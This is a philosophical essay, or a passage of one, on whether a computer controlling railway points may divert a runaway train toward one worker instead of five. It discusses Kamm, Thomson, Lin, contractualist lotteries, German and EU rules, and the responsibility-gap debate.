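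Kamm would resist basing the permission on the job. If the driver could save the five by toppling a rock that would hurt nobody, he would have to do it, even though moving rocks isn't part of his job. So his job doesn't explain why he may turn the trolley but may not topple the man. She also compares someone who has a duty to drive a patient to hospital with someone who merely chooses to. If one may take a stranger's car to do so, so may the other. On this view, the official computer, the enthusiast's computer and the passer-by may all divert the train if the signaller may. The signaller's job would still give her a stronger personal reason to act, and the company would have a corresponding reason to make its computer act.

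Under Frowe's principle, the company would have less excuse for not diverting than a human signaller would. A signaller might say that diverting is too much to ask of her because killing a colleague would haunt her for the rest of her life, but nobody could say this on behalf of the computer.

### A setting every second

Many control systems give an output whether or not there is an emergency. Suppose the computer sends the motor a setting every second, either "main" or "side". A signaller who leaves the points alone takes no physical action, but a computer that leaves them has sent "main" about twenty times while the train came down the slope, so it is less obvious that the computer merely let the five die.

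Counting signals is probably the wrong way to decide whether the computer kills people or lets them die. An engineer could rewrite the program to send a signal only when the setting changes, and the points would behave exactly as before. It would be strange if that change could turn a killing into a case of letting people die. It seems better to ask where the train would go if the computer lost power. If the points would stay on the main track, the computer is like a signaller who keeps her hands off the lever. But if a spring would pull them over to the side track, each "main" signal keeps the train heading for the five, and the computer would be killing them, like a signaller who holds the lever to stop it moving. At a junction with no resting position, where the computer has to choose a route for each train, it would be like the driver at a fork, who kills someone either way.

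Two of Kamm's cases support looking at the train's course. If a driver's trolley has stopped at a crossroads and will kill either Jim or Joe, the driver may toss a coin between them. If a trolley is already heading for Joe, it seems that a bystander shouldn't toss a coin to decide whether to send it to Jim instead. So if there were one worker on each track and the points were set for the main track, the computer shouldn't choose a track at random every second, even though its program requires an output that often.

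With five people against one, the distinction is decisive only for someone who accepts Thomson's later view. They would have to say that whether the computer may save the five depends on the spring in the mechanism. That may be a reason to doubt the view, since the spring is such a small detail to decide so serious a question.

### A cost test for something that cannot die

Thomson's argument depends on whether the bystander would be willing to sacrifice his own life. A computer has no life to sacrifice, and this could count for or against allowing it to divert. One might say that it must never divert, because it would be imposing a sacrifice on the worker that it could never make itself. Alternatively, Thomson's test might apply only to choosers who have something to lose, in which case it wouldn't rule out the computer's diverting. Neither answer is attractive, because the worker dies whether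 a person or a computer diverts, and it is hard to see why his protection should depend on whether the chooser is mortal.

Adding a third track that leads to an unoccupied equipment hut containing the computer wouldn't help. If the program always chose this track, the computer would "sacrifice itself" every time, but the railway would lose only some hardware, and a signaller should obviously send the train there too. This wouldn't show what the computer is permitted to do to the worker when there is no third track.

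Shaver raises a related difficulty for Thomson. A bystander who is unwilling to die could disqualify himself and find someone else who can decide solely on the reasons for and against turning the trolley. In Shaver's example, the replacement would have been willing to turn it onto herself. A computer also looks like a convenient replacement because it has no life to lose, but it hasn't shown any willingness to die. If handing the decision to a computer were enough to remove the objection, the objection can't have had much to do with the worker. Thomson can still argue that the worker didn't consent, but that applies equally to the signaller, the passer-by and the computer. It is fairer to ask whether the designer would accept the same rule with himself on the side track, but that question concerns a choice made before the emergency.

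Kamm's version of impartiality raises a subtler worry, because her bystander has to accept that someone else could turn a trolley on him, and no one could do this to the computer. The computer doesn't share the risk that FitzPatrick appeals to. But the people who use the railway do, and if they could reasonably accept a norm of diverting trains towards fewer people, it isn't clear why it should matter that the computer applying the norm runs no risk.

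### When the signaller has a recommendation

The computer's advice doesn't change the advised signaller's relation to the six people. If she pulls the lever, she kills the side-track worker, and if she leaves it, the train kills the five. If the constraint on killing forbids her to pull it, advice from a computer can't make it permissible, any more than a shout from a colleague could. Advice can change what she has good reason to believe, but in the points case she can already see both tracks. Consulting the computer doesn't change a passer-by's role either.

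Her position does change if the computer will move the points unless she stops it. If she does nothing, she lets the computer kill the one worker. If she steps in before the points move, she prevents that killing and lets the five die. If she steps in afterwards, the train is already on course for the side track, and by moving the points back she would kill five people to save one. So if she hesitates for a few seconds before overriding the computer, her intervention may be much harder to justify, even though the same five people would die.

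### Whether people judge by role

Some evidence suggests that people's judgments depend on the role of the person who diverts the train. *The outlandish, the realistic, and the real* (Gold, Pulford and Colman, 2014) cites an earlier experiment in which 84% of participants said that a passenger on the runaway train, who is already involved but isn't driving, may turn it onto the side track, compared with 65% for a bystander.

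Gold and colleagues then ran an experiment with 1,215 people, nearly all online. Each person read one of six stories about a man called Peter. In the train stories, he was either walking near the tracks or riding on the train after its driver had fainted. In the game show stories, he was either a contestant or an audience member, and he could press a button to save five contestants' winnings at the expense of a sixth contestant's. Each contestant's winnings were either £200,000 or £10, depending on the story. Participants said whether Peter should act and rated how right acting would be, from −3 to +3.

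In the train story, more people thought the passenger should act than thought the bystander should, and participants rated the passenger's action as somewhat more right. In the game show story, people favoured action by the audience member over action by the contestant when £200,000 was at stake. With £10 at stake, the difference wasn't statistically significant. So being involved in the situation counted in favour of acting on the train and against it on the game show, although both stories offered the same trade of one for five. Gold and colleagues suggest that the setting may affect who seems to have the right to cause the harm. Participants didn't think the involved person had a greater responsibility to act in either setting.

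The second study ran the £10 game in a laboratory with 202 people and real money. Some participants had to decide whether to press the button, and others judged what a player or an audience member should do. Among observers who took a side, 67.4% thought a player should press it, compared with 46.7% for an audience member, so the direction of the difference had reversed again. The difference was only just statistically significant, and it was not significant on the full nine-point scale. Players and audience members who actually had the button behaved almost identically, with about 79% and 77% pressing it.

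The observer's role mattered as well. When audience members judged a player, 78% thought that the player should press the button. When players judged an audience member, only 36% thought so, and most apparently wanted the outsider not to intervene. None of these experiments compared a driver with a signaller, and an effect that changes direction between a train, a game show and a laboratory is a poor guide to what anyone is permitted to do. The results do suggest that reactions to a computer at the points could depend on whether people see it as part of the railway or as an intruder. Experiments comparing humans with robots don't automatically separate this from the effect of its being a machine.

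## Choosing the rule in advance instead of in the emergency

The signaller has twenty seconds to decide about six particular people, while whoever wrote the computer's rule may have had a year and didn't know who would be on the tracks. Huang argues similarly in *Law's Halo and the Moral Machine* that by the time a driverless car has an accident, its software already contains some way of making the decision, whether it came from a programmer or from training. The designer's choice also covers every accident that fits the rule, rather than the single accident the signaller faces, and a railway company might install the same software at two hundred junctions.

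A railway could adopt such a rule without a computer by printing "send a runaway towards the smaller number" in its rule book and training its signallers to obey. Some might freeze or refuse, whereas the fixed-rule machine will follow its rule unless it breaks. A railway with human signallers can also avoid choosing a rule and hope that the situation never comes up. The designer of the automatic system can't avoid the choice, because the computer will do something when a runaway train approaches, even if that is only to leave the points alone.

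### Premeditation

The philosopher Patrick Lin has argued that choosing in advance makes a moral difference. In *Why Ethics Matters for Autonomous Cars*, Lin (2016) imagines a driverless car that has stopped at an intersection to let some children cross. A truck is about to hit it from behind, which would damage the car and might give the passenger whiplash. The car's program makes it dodge such collisions when it safely can, so it turns right. The truck then drives through the crossing and kills two of the children.

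A human driver might have done the same thing in a panic. Lin thinks that this would be easier to forgive, for roughly these reasons:

1. Someone who reacts in a split second acts without forethought or malice, so we can forgive a bad choice.
2. A programmer works far from the scene, a year or more ahead, and under no such pressure.
3. Either she meant the car to behave as it did in a case like this, or the possibility never occurred to her.
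4. If she meant it, the deaths could be seen as premeditated homicide. If it never occurred to her, she was grossly negligent.

This argument shows that the programmer can't use haste as an excuse, but not that choosing in advance makes the choice worse. Lin's programmer wrote a rule that sacrificed children's lives to protect a passenger from whiplash, which would have been a bad choice whether made quickly or slowly. Somebody who decides after a year's thought that a runaway train should hit one person rather than five may have made a good choice, and more carefully than the signaller could. Hospitals decide before a disaster which patients to treat first, and few people think worse of a doctor for following that plan.

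Premeditation probably makes a murder worse because the murderer had time to abandon the plan and went ahead anyway. If diverting the train is permissible, the designer had no wrongful plan to abandon. If it is wrong, the time she had makes her more blameworthy than a signaller who made the same choice in twenty seconds. So premeditation matters a good deal to blame, but it has no bearing on whether the rule is right.

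A designer who programs the computer to leave the points alone also acts with forethought, knowing that five people will die in a case like this one. Calling only the diverting rule premeditated homicide assumes that diverting kills someone while leaving the points alone merely lets people die. Lin notes that manufacturers have a legal reason to care about this distinction. If a car's safety system doesn't take over from a careless driver who is about to hit five pedestrians, the manufacturer may not be responsible for those deaths, but if the system takes over and swerves into one pedestrian, the manufacturer is responsible for killing someone.

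Lin's two possibilities fit the trained controller less well. In Stanford CIS's *Self-Driving Cars Will Teach Themselves to Save Lives—But Also Take Them*, he says that a choice programmed in advance is a deliberate decision made with forethought. But the trained controller's builders may never have considered this case. That oversight may be negligent, but a designer who tested the controller on thousands of scenes and missed this one hasn't been grossly negligent. Chen and Xie have run an experiment on whether ordinary people judge programmers as severely as Lin does.

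A company that chooses its rule in advance can also be asked what the rule is. Nyholm (2018), in *The ethics of crashes with self-driving cars*, recounts that Christoph von Hugo of Mercedes said at the 2016 Paris motor show that the company's self-driving cars would always put their occupants first. After an outcry, he retracted the statement. Plenty of human drivers would presumably protect their own passengers too, but nobody asks them to announce a policy. According to Huang, Mercedes's parent company, Daimler, responded with a press release denying that programmers or automated systems are entitled to weigh the value of human lives. A railway could perhaps follow that principle by never diverting a train towards anybody, but in the points case four more people would die than if the train were diverted.

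### A rule that all six could accept

The designer's distance from the emergency may also be an advantage. The designer can ask which rule the workers themselves would choose before they know where they will be standing, whereas the signaller can see who will die if she pulls the lever.

Suppose the six workers draw lots each morning for their places, five on the main track and one on the side track. If a runaway train comes that day, a worker who hasn't yet drawn has a 5/6 chance of dying under a rule never to divert, because everyone on the main track would die, and a 1/6 chance under a rule to divert, because only the worker on the side track would die. Runaway trains may be extremely rare, but that reduces both risks in the same proportion. Before the draw, all six therefore have a selfish reason to prefer the rule that diverts.

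Suppose instead that positions are not assigned by lot and the same worker is always on the side track. If there is a runaway, he faces no risk from the train under a rule of never diverting and certain death under a rule of diverting, so he has no selfish reason to agree to the diverting rule. The table shows a worker's risk of death in a runaway under both rules and under a third that chooses the track by tossing a fair coin.

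| Where the worker stands | Never divert | Always divert | Toss a coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draws lots with the others | 5/6 | 1/6 | 1/2 |
| Always on the main track | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Always on the side track | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| On the side track three days in four | 1/4 | 3/4 | 1/2 |

More generally, if a worker spends a share *s* of his days on the side track, his risk is 1 − *s* under the rule that never diverts and *s* under the rule that diverts. He gains from diverting if *s* is less than a half. Exactly one person is on the side track each day, so the six shares add up to 1 and at most one worker can have a share above a half. The agreement therefore holds even if the draw is somewhat unfair, and fails only if the railway puts one person on the side track at least half the time.

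The railway company can rotate its staff in advance, but by the time the train breaks away, the signaller can't change who has been working where. If the company does this, it can honestly say that the rule had been in the interest of the worker who dies, too.

Some philosophers hope that agreement of this kind will replace adding up lives. Fried (2015), in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation*, calls reasoning aggregative if it ranks principles at least partly by their expected costs and benefits, summed across everyone affected. Contractualists judge a principle by whether the people it affects could agree to it. Fried explains that requiring unanimous hypothetical agreement was meant to limit such sums, since a person who stands to lose can refuse. When the workers draw lots, each compares two risks to himself, so none has to accept a loss for the others' sake. Yet they reach the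 same answer as someone who counts deaths, because six risks of 5/6 make five expected deaths and six risks of 1/6 make one.

Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller have made a related argument about cars. According to Nyholm, they hold that everybody has self-interested reasons to want all cars to use the same settings, those that give people the best chance of surviving an accident. Others would let owners choose, for example with an "ethical knob" in each car. The railway needs a common rule because six workers can't each have their own setting on one set of points.

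### What the agreement leaves open

People who would have agreed to a rule haven't necessarily agreed to it. Thomson's later argument against the bystander relied partly on the workman not having consented to be sacrificed. If the six had actually voted for the diverting rule before drawing lots, that objection would be much weaker, although the man on the side track might still plead to be spared when he saw the train. If the designer only worked out that they would have voted for it, Thomson could reply that the man never gave up anything.

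The argument from lots also seems to justify too much. In "The Survival Lottery" (1975), the British philosopher John Harris imagined a lottery that picks healthy people whose organs will save several others. Suppose five of six people will need a transplant, and nobody knows who will stay healthy. If surgeons never take organs from the healthy person, each person's risk of death is 5/6, and if they always do, it is 1/6. The numbers are the same as for the workers, but the surgeon horrifies most people and the signaller does not.

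One could accept the lottery, or object that a selfish reason to agree is not enough. Kamm's Principle of Permissible Harm offers a basis for this objection. As Keeling (2019) describes it in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, the principle allows an event that saves the greater number to kill someone as well, but forbids killing someone merely as a means to saving the others. Turning the train away from the five saves them and also kills the side-track worker. His death contributes nothing to the rescue, whereas the surgeon needs the patient's organs. On this view, agreement can strengthen the case for a rule only if the way the rule kills people is already acceptable.

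The philosopher Alexander Pruss (2022) considers a policy of repeatedly pushing a bystander in front of a trolley, where each push is dangerous but not certain to kill. He was at first attracted to the idea that it matters whether the policy uses the same bystander every time. Repeatedly pushing one person is unjust because it imposes a burden that will probably kill him, while pushing a different person each time might be permissible. He then realized that using different bystanders amounts to a lethal lottery, because one of them will almost certainly die.

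The workers' lottery is easier to defend than Pruss's case. His bystanders were in no danger until somebody adopted the policy, and they face the risk for other people's benefit, whereas any of the six workers could have been on the main track. But if the railway always picks the person on the side track from a separate group, such as lone track inspectors, the policy is much closer to what worried Pruss. An inspector who always works alone will be in the minority wherever he goes, so rotating him between junctions won't help him.

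Lin describes a similar problem on the road. If a car has to hit one of two motorcyclists, a program that minimises harm will steer into the one wearing a helmet because he is more likely to survive. It therefore penalises responsible riders and may encourage some of them to stop wearing helmets. A single driver who made this choice would have no such effect, because riders wouldn't expect the next driver to do the same. If a rule for the points were published, inspectors might similarly refuse to work alone, or take enough colleagues to outnumber the people on the other track.

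Tossing a coin instead of always diverting the train would reduce the risk of death for a worker who always stands on the side track from 1 to 1/2 and give everybody the same chance. Some people find that fair, but it raises the expected number of deaths from one to three. Lin is uneasy about leaving such a choice to chance when there may be reasons to prefer one outcome. Because the railway can't tell this worker that the diverting rule is good for him, it has to justify the rule to him by saying that five lives matter more than one and that it may act on that. If a signaller would be permitted to divert the train without the worker's agreement, the railway may also be permitted to install the rule without his agreement.

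### Whether the points case is any use to a designer

Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids argued in 2016 that programming cars for accidents is less like the trolley problem than many writers had assumed. Nyholm gives their three reasons in his survey. First, trolley cases include only a few morally relevant facts, whereas programmers have to deal with the full complexity of traffic. Second, philosophers ask readers to set aside moral and legal responsibility, which is a central question after a real crash. Third, the outcomes in a trolley case are certain, while programmers don't know what situations their cars will meet and must assess risks.

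Nyholm's later chapter, *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem* (2023), illustrates the point about responsibility with companies' responses to three real crashes, none of which involved a choice between five people and one. Google accepted partial responsibility when one of its cars hit a bus in 2016. Tesla denied responsibility for the death of a man whose car failed to detect a white truck against a bright sky. Uber offered a financial settlement to the family of Elaine Herzberg, whom one of its test cars killed in Arizona in 2018.

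In the points case, the computer can predict with certainty what will happen, but its designer is writing a rule for accidents that haven't happened yet. In some of them, the people on the main track might be able to get clear. Suppose the five people on the main track have a chance *h* of all escaping together and otherwise all die, while the person on the side track has no chance of escape. Leaving the points causes 5(1 − *h*) deaths on average, and diverting causes one. Diverting causes fewer deaths on average only if *h* is less than 4/5. A machine that only compares the number of people on each track would divert even if *h* were 9/10, killing one person to prevent an average of half a death.

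Keeling accepts that risk creates an additional problem, but he doesn't think it makes trolley cases irrelevant. On the standard model of decisions under risk, for each action, the program multiplies the moral value of the outcome in each possible state of the world by the probability of that state and adds up the results. It then picks the action with the highest total. Trolley cases help to settle which features of an outcome affect its value, which has to be done before anybody can calculate an expected value.

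In the signal box example, suppose that killing one person is as bad as letting *k* people die. Leaving the points then scores −5(1 − *h*), and diverting scores −*k*. If *k* is 1, the computer should divert when *h* is below 0.8. If *k* is 3, it should divert only when *h* is below 0.4, and if *k* is 6 it should never divert, even when the five are certain to die. Engineers can estimate *h* from how quickly people get off a track, but choosing *k* requires moral arguments like those of Foot, Thomson and Kamm. The model can't easily represent a strict side constraint on killing, because someone who accepts one won't want to give *k* any finite value.

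Another objection is that such dilemmas won't happen. Keeling reports an argument by the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich that a car going slowly enough to make a meaningful choice is unlikely to face a dilemma, while a car going fast enough to face one probably can't control who gets hurt. According to Nyholm, Rebecca Davnall has argued that a car with working brakes does best simply to brake hard. These are good arguments about cars, but they don't apply to the signal box, because the points are fixed to the ground and work normally even though the train's brakes have failed.

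Keeling thinks a dilemma can be useful even if it never occurs. In the same way, no real gas is ideal, but the ideal gas law still describes how pressure, volume and temperature are related in many real gases. In one of his examples, a motorcyclist is skidding towards a crowd. A driverless car can brake and let him hit the crowd, or accelerate into him, killing him but saving the crowd. Keeling thinks it is permissible for the car to brake. If he is right, minimising harm can't be the only thing that matters, and engineers who make it their main goal have left something out.

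Himmelreich also objected that trolley cases suit machines that follow explicit rules, whereas engineers increasingly rely on neural networks, which learn from examples. Keeling agrees that this defeats any proposal to give a car trolley cases as instructions. But he distinguishes a criterion of rightness, which explains why an act is right, from a procedure for making decisions. Saving the greater number might be what makes diverting right, even if it would be a bad instruction to install. If the cameras kept mistaking piles of tools for people, a cruder rule could save more lives. The criterion could also guide the people who choose the scenes for the trained controller and check the results, even though it appears nowhere in the program.

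Himmelreich also objects that people disagree about moral principles, so society needs a political compromise more than a solution to the trolley problem. Keeling replies that a solution may need broad acceptance, but acceptance alone doesn't make it right. A rule that spared the company's managers wouldn't be good just because six out of six workers voted for it.

A designer who is sure that the signaller should divert the train still needs a reason to program the computer to do the same. Lawlor (2022), in *The Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, assumes that one should divert the trolley, but argues that driverless cars should not swerve to avoid somebody if this would put others at risk, because of how moral and legal responsibilities are distributed. His conclusion may not extend to the railway. On a road, the people in a car's path and the people beside it may have quite different responsibilities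 for keeping clear, whereas in the points case the company sent all six workers to where they are.

### Justified or only excused

Criminal law distinguishes between justification and excuse, and the distinction bears directly on the designer. An act that would normally be a crime is justified if it wasn't wrong in the circumstances, and excused if it was wrong but the person doesn't deserve punishment for it. A woman who hits an attacker in self-defence has a justification, while a man who commits a crime because a gunman threatens to shoot him may have only an excuse. A justification normally covers anybody who helps with the act, but an excuse covers only the person who was under pressure.

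In Welzel's case, a switchman diverts a freight train away from a full passenger train and kills several track workers. German law doesn't let him justify this by the number of lives saved, because it doesn't treat several lives as worth more than one. The criminal code's excuse of necessity doesn't apply either, because it covers someone who acts to save himself, a relative or another person close to him, and the passengers are strangers. Welzel proposed an excuse outside the code, under which the switchman acts unlawfully but isn't held guilty for what he did in such a conflict.

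If this is right, the designer is harder to excuse than the switchman, whose excuse depends on his having to choose on the spot between terrible options. The designer faces no such conflict when she writes the program, and no life depends on how quickly she finishes it. She also knows, if Welzel is right, that the act she is preparing is unlawful. This is a better version of Lin's complaint because it explains why the same outcome can be forgivable in the switchman but not in the designer, without assuming that planning is bad in itself.

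The result depends on treating the switchman's act as only excused, not justified. The Model Penal Code, which has influenced American criminal law, treats an act as justified when the harm the person tries to avoid is greater than the harm the law against that act is meant to prevent. If killing one person to save five qualifies, the switchman's act is lawful, and it's hard to see why writing a program that does the same thing should be a crime. The legal answer therefore depends on the moral one. A designer may arrange the diversion in advance if diverting is permissible, but not if it is wrong and only forgivable in a person under pressure.

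### The German rules for cars

In 2017, an ethics commission on automated driving set up by Germany's transport ministry published twenty rules. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan note in *The Trolley, the Bull Bar, and Why Engineers Should Care* that the first two are about safety. Under these rules, the main purpose of automated transport is to make everybody on the road safer, and authorities shouldn't license an automated system unless it promises to reduce harm.

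The eighth rule, which the encyclopedia article *Trolley problem* quotes at length, deals with dilemmas and applies the distinction between unlawfulness and guilt to programmers. Under the rule, a human driver who kills one person in an emergency to save others would be acting unlawfully but "would not necessarily be acting culpably". Judges reach such verdicts afterwards, in light of the special circumstances, and the commission held that these verdicts can't readily become general judgments made in advance, or programs. It added that technical systems can't be standardised in a way that would replace the decision of a responsible driver who has the moral capacity to judge correctly.

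The ninth rule forbids any distinction between potential victims by age, sex, or physical or mental condition, and it forbids offsetting victims against one another. Under the same rule, general programming to reduce the number of personal injuries may be justifiable, but those who create the risks of traffic must not sacrifice people who aren't involved.

The commission used reasoning close to the argument from lots to explain how a program can reduce the number of victims without offsetting them against each other. If a program reduces the risk to every road user equally, it was in the interest even of those it eventually sacrifices, before anyone could know who they would be. The commission compared this with vaccination, which can be in everybody's interest although it will harm a few people whom nobody can identify beforehand. But its members didn't fully agree on the subject, and it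 refused to conclude that one may sacrifice a person in an emergency to save several others.

A rule of diverting the train would pass this test if the workers drew lots for their positions, since it would lower everyone's risk equally, but it would fail if one man always worked on the side track, since it would raise his risk. The ban on sacrificing uninvolved people is harder to apply. The side-track worker is involved because he works on the railway and accepts some of its dangers, but the train wasn't going to hit him. Dietmar Hübner and Lucie White, whose work Nyholm discusses, have argued that the early writing on the trolley problem can help draw the line between involved and uninvolved people. Foot and Thomson would draw it by asking what rights or claims each person has, so the line won't be clear to anyone who is still unsure whether the bystander may turn the trolley.

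In 2021, Germany passed a law on autonomous driving that turned some of this into technical requirements. A self-driving car must have a system designed to avoid accidents and reduce harm. If every option causes harm, the system must give human life the highest priority, and if every option endangers someone's life, it must not weigh those lives by personal characteristics. The law doesn't expressly settle whether the system may consider the number of lives at risk, which is the question in the points case. It applies only to motor vehicles on roads.

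### The European AI Act and railways

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can effectively oversee them in use, including by overriding or stopping them. This duty does not apply directly to railway signalling. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes safety components for road traffic and for the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, but not for railways. Mainline railway equipment comes under a separate directive. When the European Commission makes new rules under that directive for AI safety components, it must take the Act's requirements into account, including human oversight. The Act therefore sets no date from which a computer at the points must have a human overseer. That depends on when the Commission adds such a requirement to the railway rules, and on what those rules require for decisions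 that must be made in twenty seconds.

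## Who is responsible when the computer decides alone

Suppose the freight train breaks away while the signaller is at lunch and nobody is overseeing the computer. The computer diverts the train, and the side-track worker dies. His family wants to know who is responsible. The railway company runs the computer, a supplier designed it, and a government inspector approved it, but none of them heard about the train until afterwards.

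### Control, knowledge and moral capacity

Philosophers usually set three conditions for blaming someone for a harm. The person must have had some control over what happened, must have known the relevant facts or been able to find them out, and must be able to understand moral reasons and act on them. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) holds that an agent is responsible only if he knows the particular facts surrounding his action and can freely choose among suitable alternatives based on those facts.

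The computer meets the conditions of control and knowledge in a loose sense. The points moved because of its output, they would have stayed where they were if it had detected more people on the side track, and its information was accurate. But it lacks moral capacity, if Johnson and Alrawashdeh are right about computers. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, reached the same conclusion about autonomous weapons by asking how anyone would punish one. He argued that docking a machine's wages, locking it up or giving it electric shocks would not be punishment unless the machine suffered in such a way that people would feel they had seriously wronged it if it turned out to be innocent. A machine like that would be a moral person, so an army would gain nothing by sending it to die in a soldier's place.

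This test may be too strict, since people blame the dead, whom nobody can punish. But the dead could once understand what they were doing. Dismantling the computer in the signal box might relieve the family's anger, but it would be odd to think that doing so had punished the culprit.

The designer of the fixed-rule machine meets all three conditions. She wrote the rule that moved the points, knew that it would kill one person to save five, and could have written a different rule. The designer of the trained controller had less control and knowledge, since she may not have been able to predict which track it would pick.

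The operator decided to connect the program to the motor, and could have kept a signaller on duty instead. What the operator knew depends on what the supplier told it and what it asked. According to Matthias, responsibility normally passes from a manufacturer to an operator through the operating manual, which describes how the machine will behave. Whoever then uses the machine accepts responsibility for that behaviour. If a man burns his house down with an ordinary candle, he is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is.

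The regulator could only approve or refuse the system, and knew little beyond what was in the test reports. An inspector who approved the system without reading those reports is still to blame.

### The responsibility-gap argument

Matthias thought the manual could no longer serve its purpose once machines learned from experience. In one of his examples, an elevator that adjusts itself to the traffic in an office tower leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted this because the elevator had changed its own settings since leaving the factory. The manufacturer also couldn't have removed such errors beforehand, since a system that learns by trial and error has to make some.

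In Sparrow's example, an autonomous aircraft deliberately bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their weapons. It has not malfunctioned or mistaken its target. It has reasons, perhaps that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. A human pilot who acted on the same reasons would face trial for a war crime.

Put together, their arguments run roughly as follows:

1. It is fair to blame someone for what a machine does only if they had enough control over its behaviour and could have known how it would behave.
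2. The more a machine learns and chooses for itself, the less its designer and operator can control or predict what it does.
3. So for some of the harm such machines do, it isn't fair to blame the designer or the operator.
4. It makes no sense to blame the machine.
5. Someone ought to be responsible for that harm.
6. So there is harm for which someone ought to be responsible, although nobody is.

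Matthias thought that society couldn't do without learning machines and would have to deal with the gap in its morals and laws. Sparrow concluded that armies shouldn't use such weapons at all, because a just war requires that someone can be responsible for each death. He compared them with child soldiers, who can make decisions their commanders don't control but aren't mature enough to be responsible for them. When child armies kill civilians, there may be nobody it would be fair to punish.

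The argument doesn't apply to the fixed-rule machine, whose designer knew what it would do. It may not apply to a trained controller that stopped learning before installation, because the railway can test the exact program that will be running. It is most likely to apply to a controller that keeps learning after installation. Runaways are too rare for such a controller to learn much about them by trial and error, but it might learn from routing ordinary traffic to keep long trains off the side track, for example, and do the same with a runaway, with terrible results.

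### Whether the people in charge lose control

Johannes Himmelreich argued in 2019 that commanders have control over whether autonomous weapons cause harm. Roughly, he counts an outcome as under a commander's control if it reliably happens when she gives an order and reliably doesn't happen when she gives none. A railway manager who decides whether to connect the motor has something close to this control over whether the computer ever kills anyone, but he may have much less control over whom it kills.

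Nyholm also thinks humans stay in charge. Danaher (2022) explains in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* that Nyholm treats the human and the machine as collaborators, with the human supervising the machine. A supervisor can be responsible for what her staff do without controlling their every movement. Other writers have compared machines with trained animals for the same reason. In *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, Schulzke answers Sparrow by pointing to the military chain of command, which already divides responsibility among people of different ranks. Railways have something similar, with a rule book and a manager for each stretch of line.

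Whether a supervisor is responsible depends mainly on how much they have to be able to predict. Suppose tests show that the controller picks the wrong track in one emergency in two hundred. If there are always five people on one track and one on the other, the average is 1.02 deaths per emergency, compared with 1 for a perfect machine. The supervisor knows this but can't tell which emergency will go wrong. Matthias argues that such figures don't help settle who is responsible, because they can't rule out a particular error. Yet people are often responsible for risks they know only as statistics. Sparrow himself accepts that an officer who orders long-range artillery fire is responsible for the shells that land in the wrong place.

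Sparrow replies that a weapon that chooses its own targets is more than a gun with poor aim, though he admits that the nature of the difference is somewhat mysterious. The difference can't be large in the signal box, because the controller has only two possible outputs and the company knows how each would affect the people on the tracks.

The company seems to be responsible for running the risk, which isn't quite the same as being responsible for the death. If an error rate of one in two hundred was acceptable, the company did nothing wrong by installing the controller and isn't to blame when it errs. If the rate was too high, the company was at fault from the day it switched the controller on, even if no train ever runs away. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, argue that the real problem is how to build machines whose level of risk is morally acceptable.

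Others have suggested that somebody could volunteer to be responsible. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, agree with Sparrow that someone has to be responsible, but think that a person of sufficiently high standing can accept responsibility in advance by signing a moral "blank check". Similarly, Alrawashdeh would let a computer decide only if the decision can be traced to a person who is willing to take responsibility for what the computer does. A railway director could promise to resign if the controller killed the wrong people, but the promise wouldn't make him guilty of carelessness, just as a mother who offers to go to prison for her son's burglary doesn't become guilty of the burglary.

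*Can we bridge AI's responsibility gap at will?* makes the more plausible proposal that people can make themselves answerable for what an AI system has done by saying so, even after the harm. A director who does this commits to explaining the death and answering the family's questions, and he can do so even if he was not at fault.

### Whether a gap would matter

Daniel Tigard rejects the premise that someone ought to be responsible. As Danaher summarises his argument, if the harm can be traced to a human, that human is responsible. If it can't, and the machine isn't a fitting target of blame, then there is no culprit and it is a mistake to demand one. Neither case leaves a responsibility gap. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp agree that there are no such gaps. They think that some harm is blameless and that blame for the rest falls indirectly on people such as designers, manufacturers and regulators.

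This is easiest to accept when the harm looks like an accident. It is harder in Sparrow's example, where the machine does what would be a war crime if a pilot did it. It would be difficult to tell the dead soldiers' families that they are confused to demand a culprit. Tigard might say that they should blame whoever sent up an aircraft capable of such a thing. That seems right if anyone had reason to suspect the aircraft could do this, but the argument was about cases in which nobody did.

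Peter Königs grants that responsibility gaps may occur but sees little reason to worry about them. Champagne (2025), in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, replies that nobody can coherently accept that such a gap exists and be indifferent to it. They disagree partly about what "gap" means. If a gap is a harm for which someone *ought* to be responsible although nobody is, Champagne must be right, because something that ought to be there is missing. If any harm for which nobody is responsible counts as a gap, then harm from a landslide counts too, and Königs can be indifferent. Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, suggest that much of the debate repeats an older one about how much weight to give to attitudes such as resentment.

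*What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) calls the concept of a responsibility gap defective and proposes replacing it with two more precise ones, "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments". This distinction seems useful on the railway. In one kind of case, somebody was at fault but the recordings that would identify them are lost. In the other, the people in charge lacked control they should have had. Better record-keeping would help with the lost recordings, but it wouldn't give anybody more control over the points.

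Strict liability is a practical way round the problem because it makes somebody pay for a harm without proof of fault. Railways were among the first businesses to face it. A Prussian law of 1838 made railway companies pay for the damage their trains caused unless the victim was at fault or the cause was an unavoidable outside event. Under such a law, liability doesn't depend on whether a signaller or a motor moved the points. New European Union product liability rules treat software as a product, so a supplier can owe compensation for a defective program even if it wasn't careless. They apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A computer that rightly diverted a train presumably wasn't defective, so these rules would do little to help the side-track worker's family claim against the supplier.

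Strict liability gives the family money, but it doesn't identify anyone who did wrong or oblige anyone to explain the death. Danaher describes a report for the European Commission that distinguishes a compensation gap (nobody to pay), a culpability gap (nobody to blame) and an accountability gap (nobody to explain publicly what happened). Matthias mentions harms that are nobody's fault, whose cost society spreads through taxes and insurance. Paying without finding fault is a decent way to treat bereaved families, but a railway could pay promptly after every accident and never investigate what its computer was doing.

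### When diverting was right

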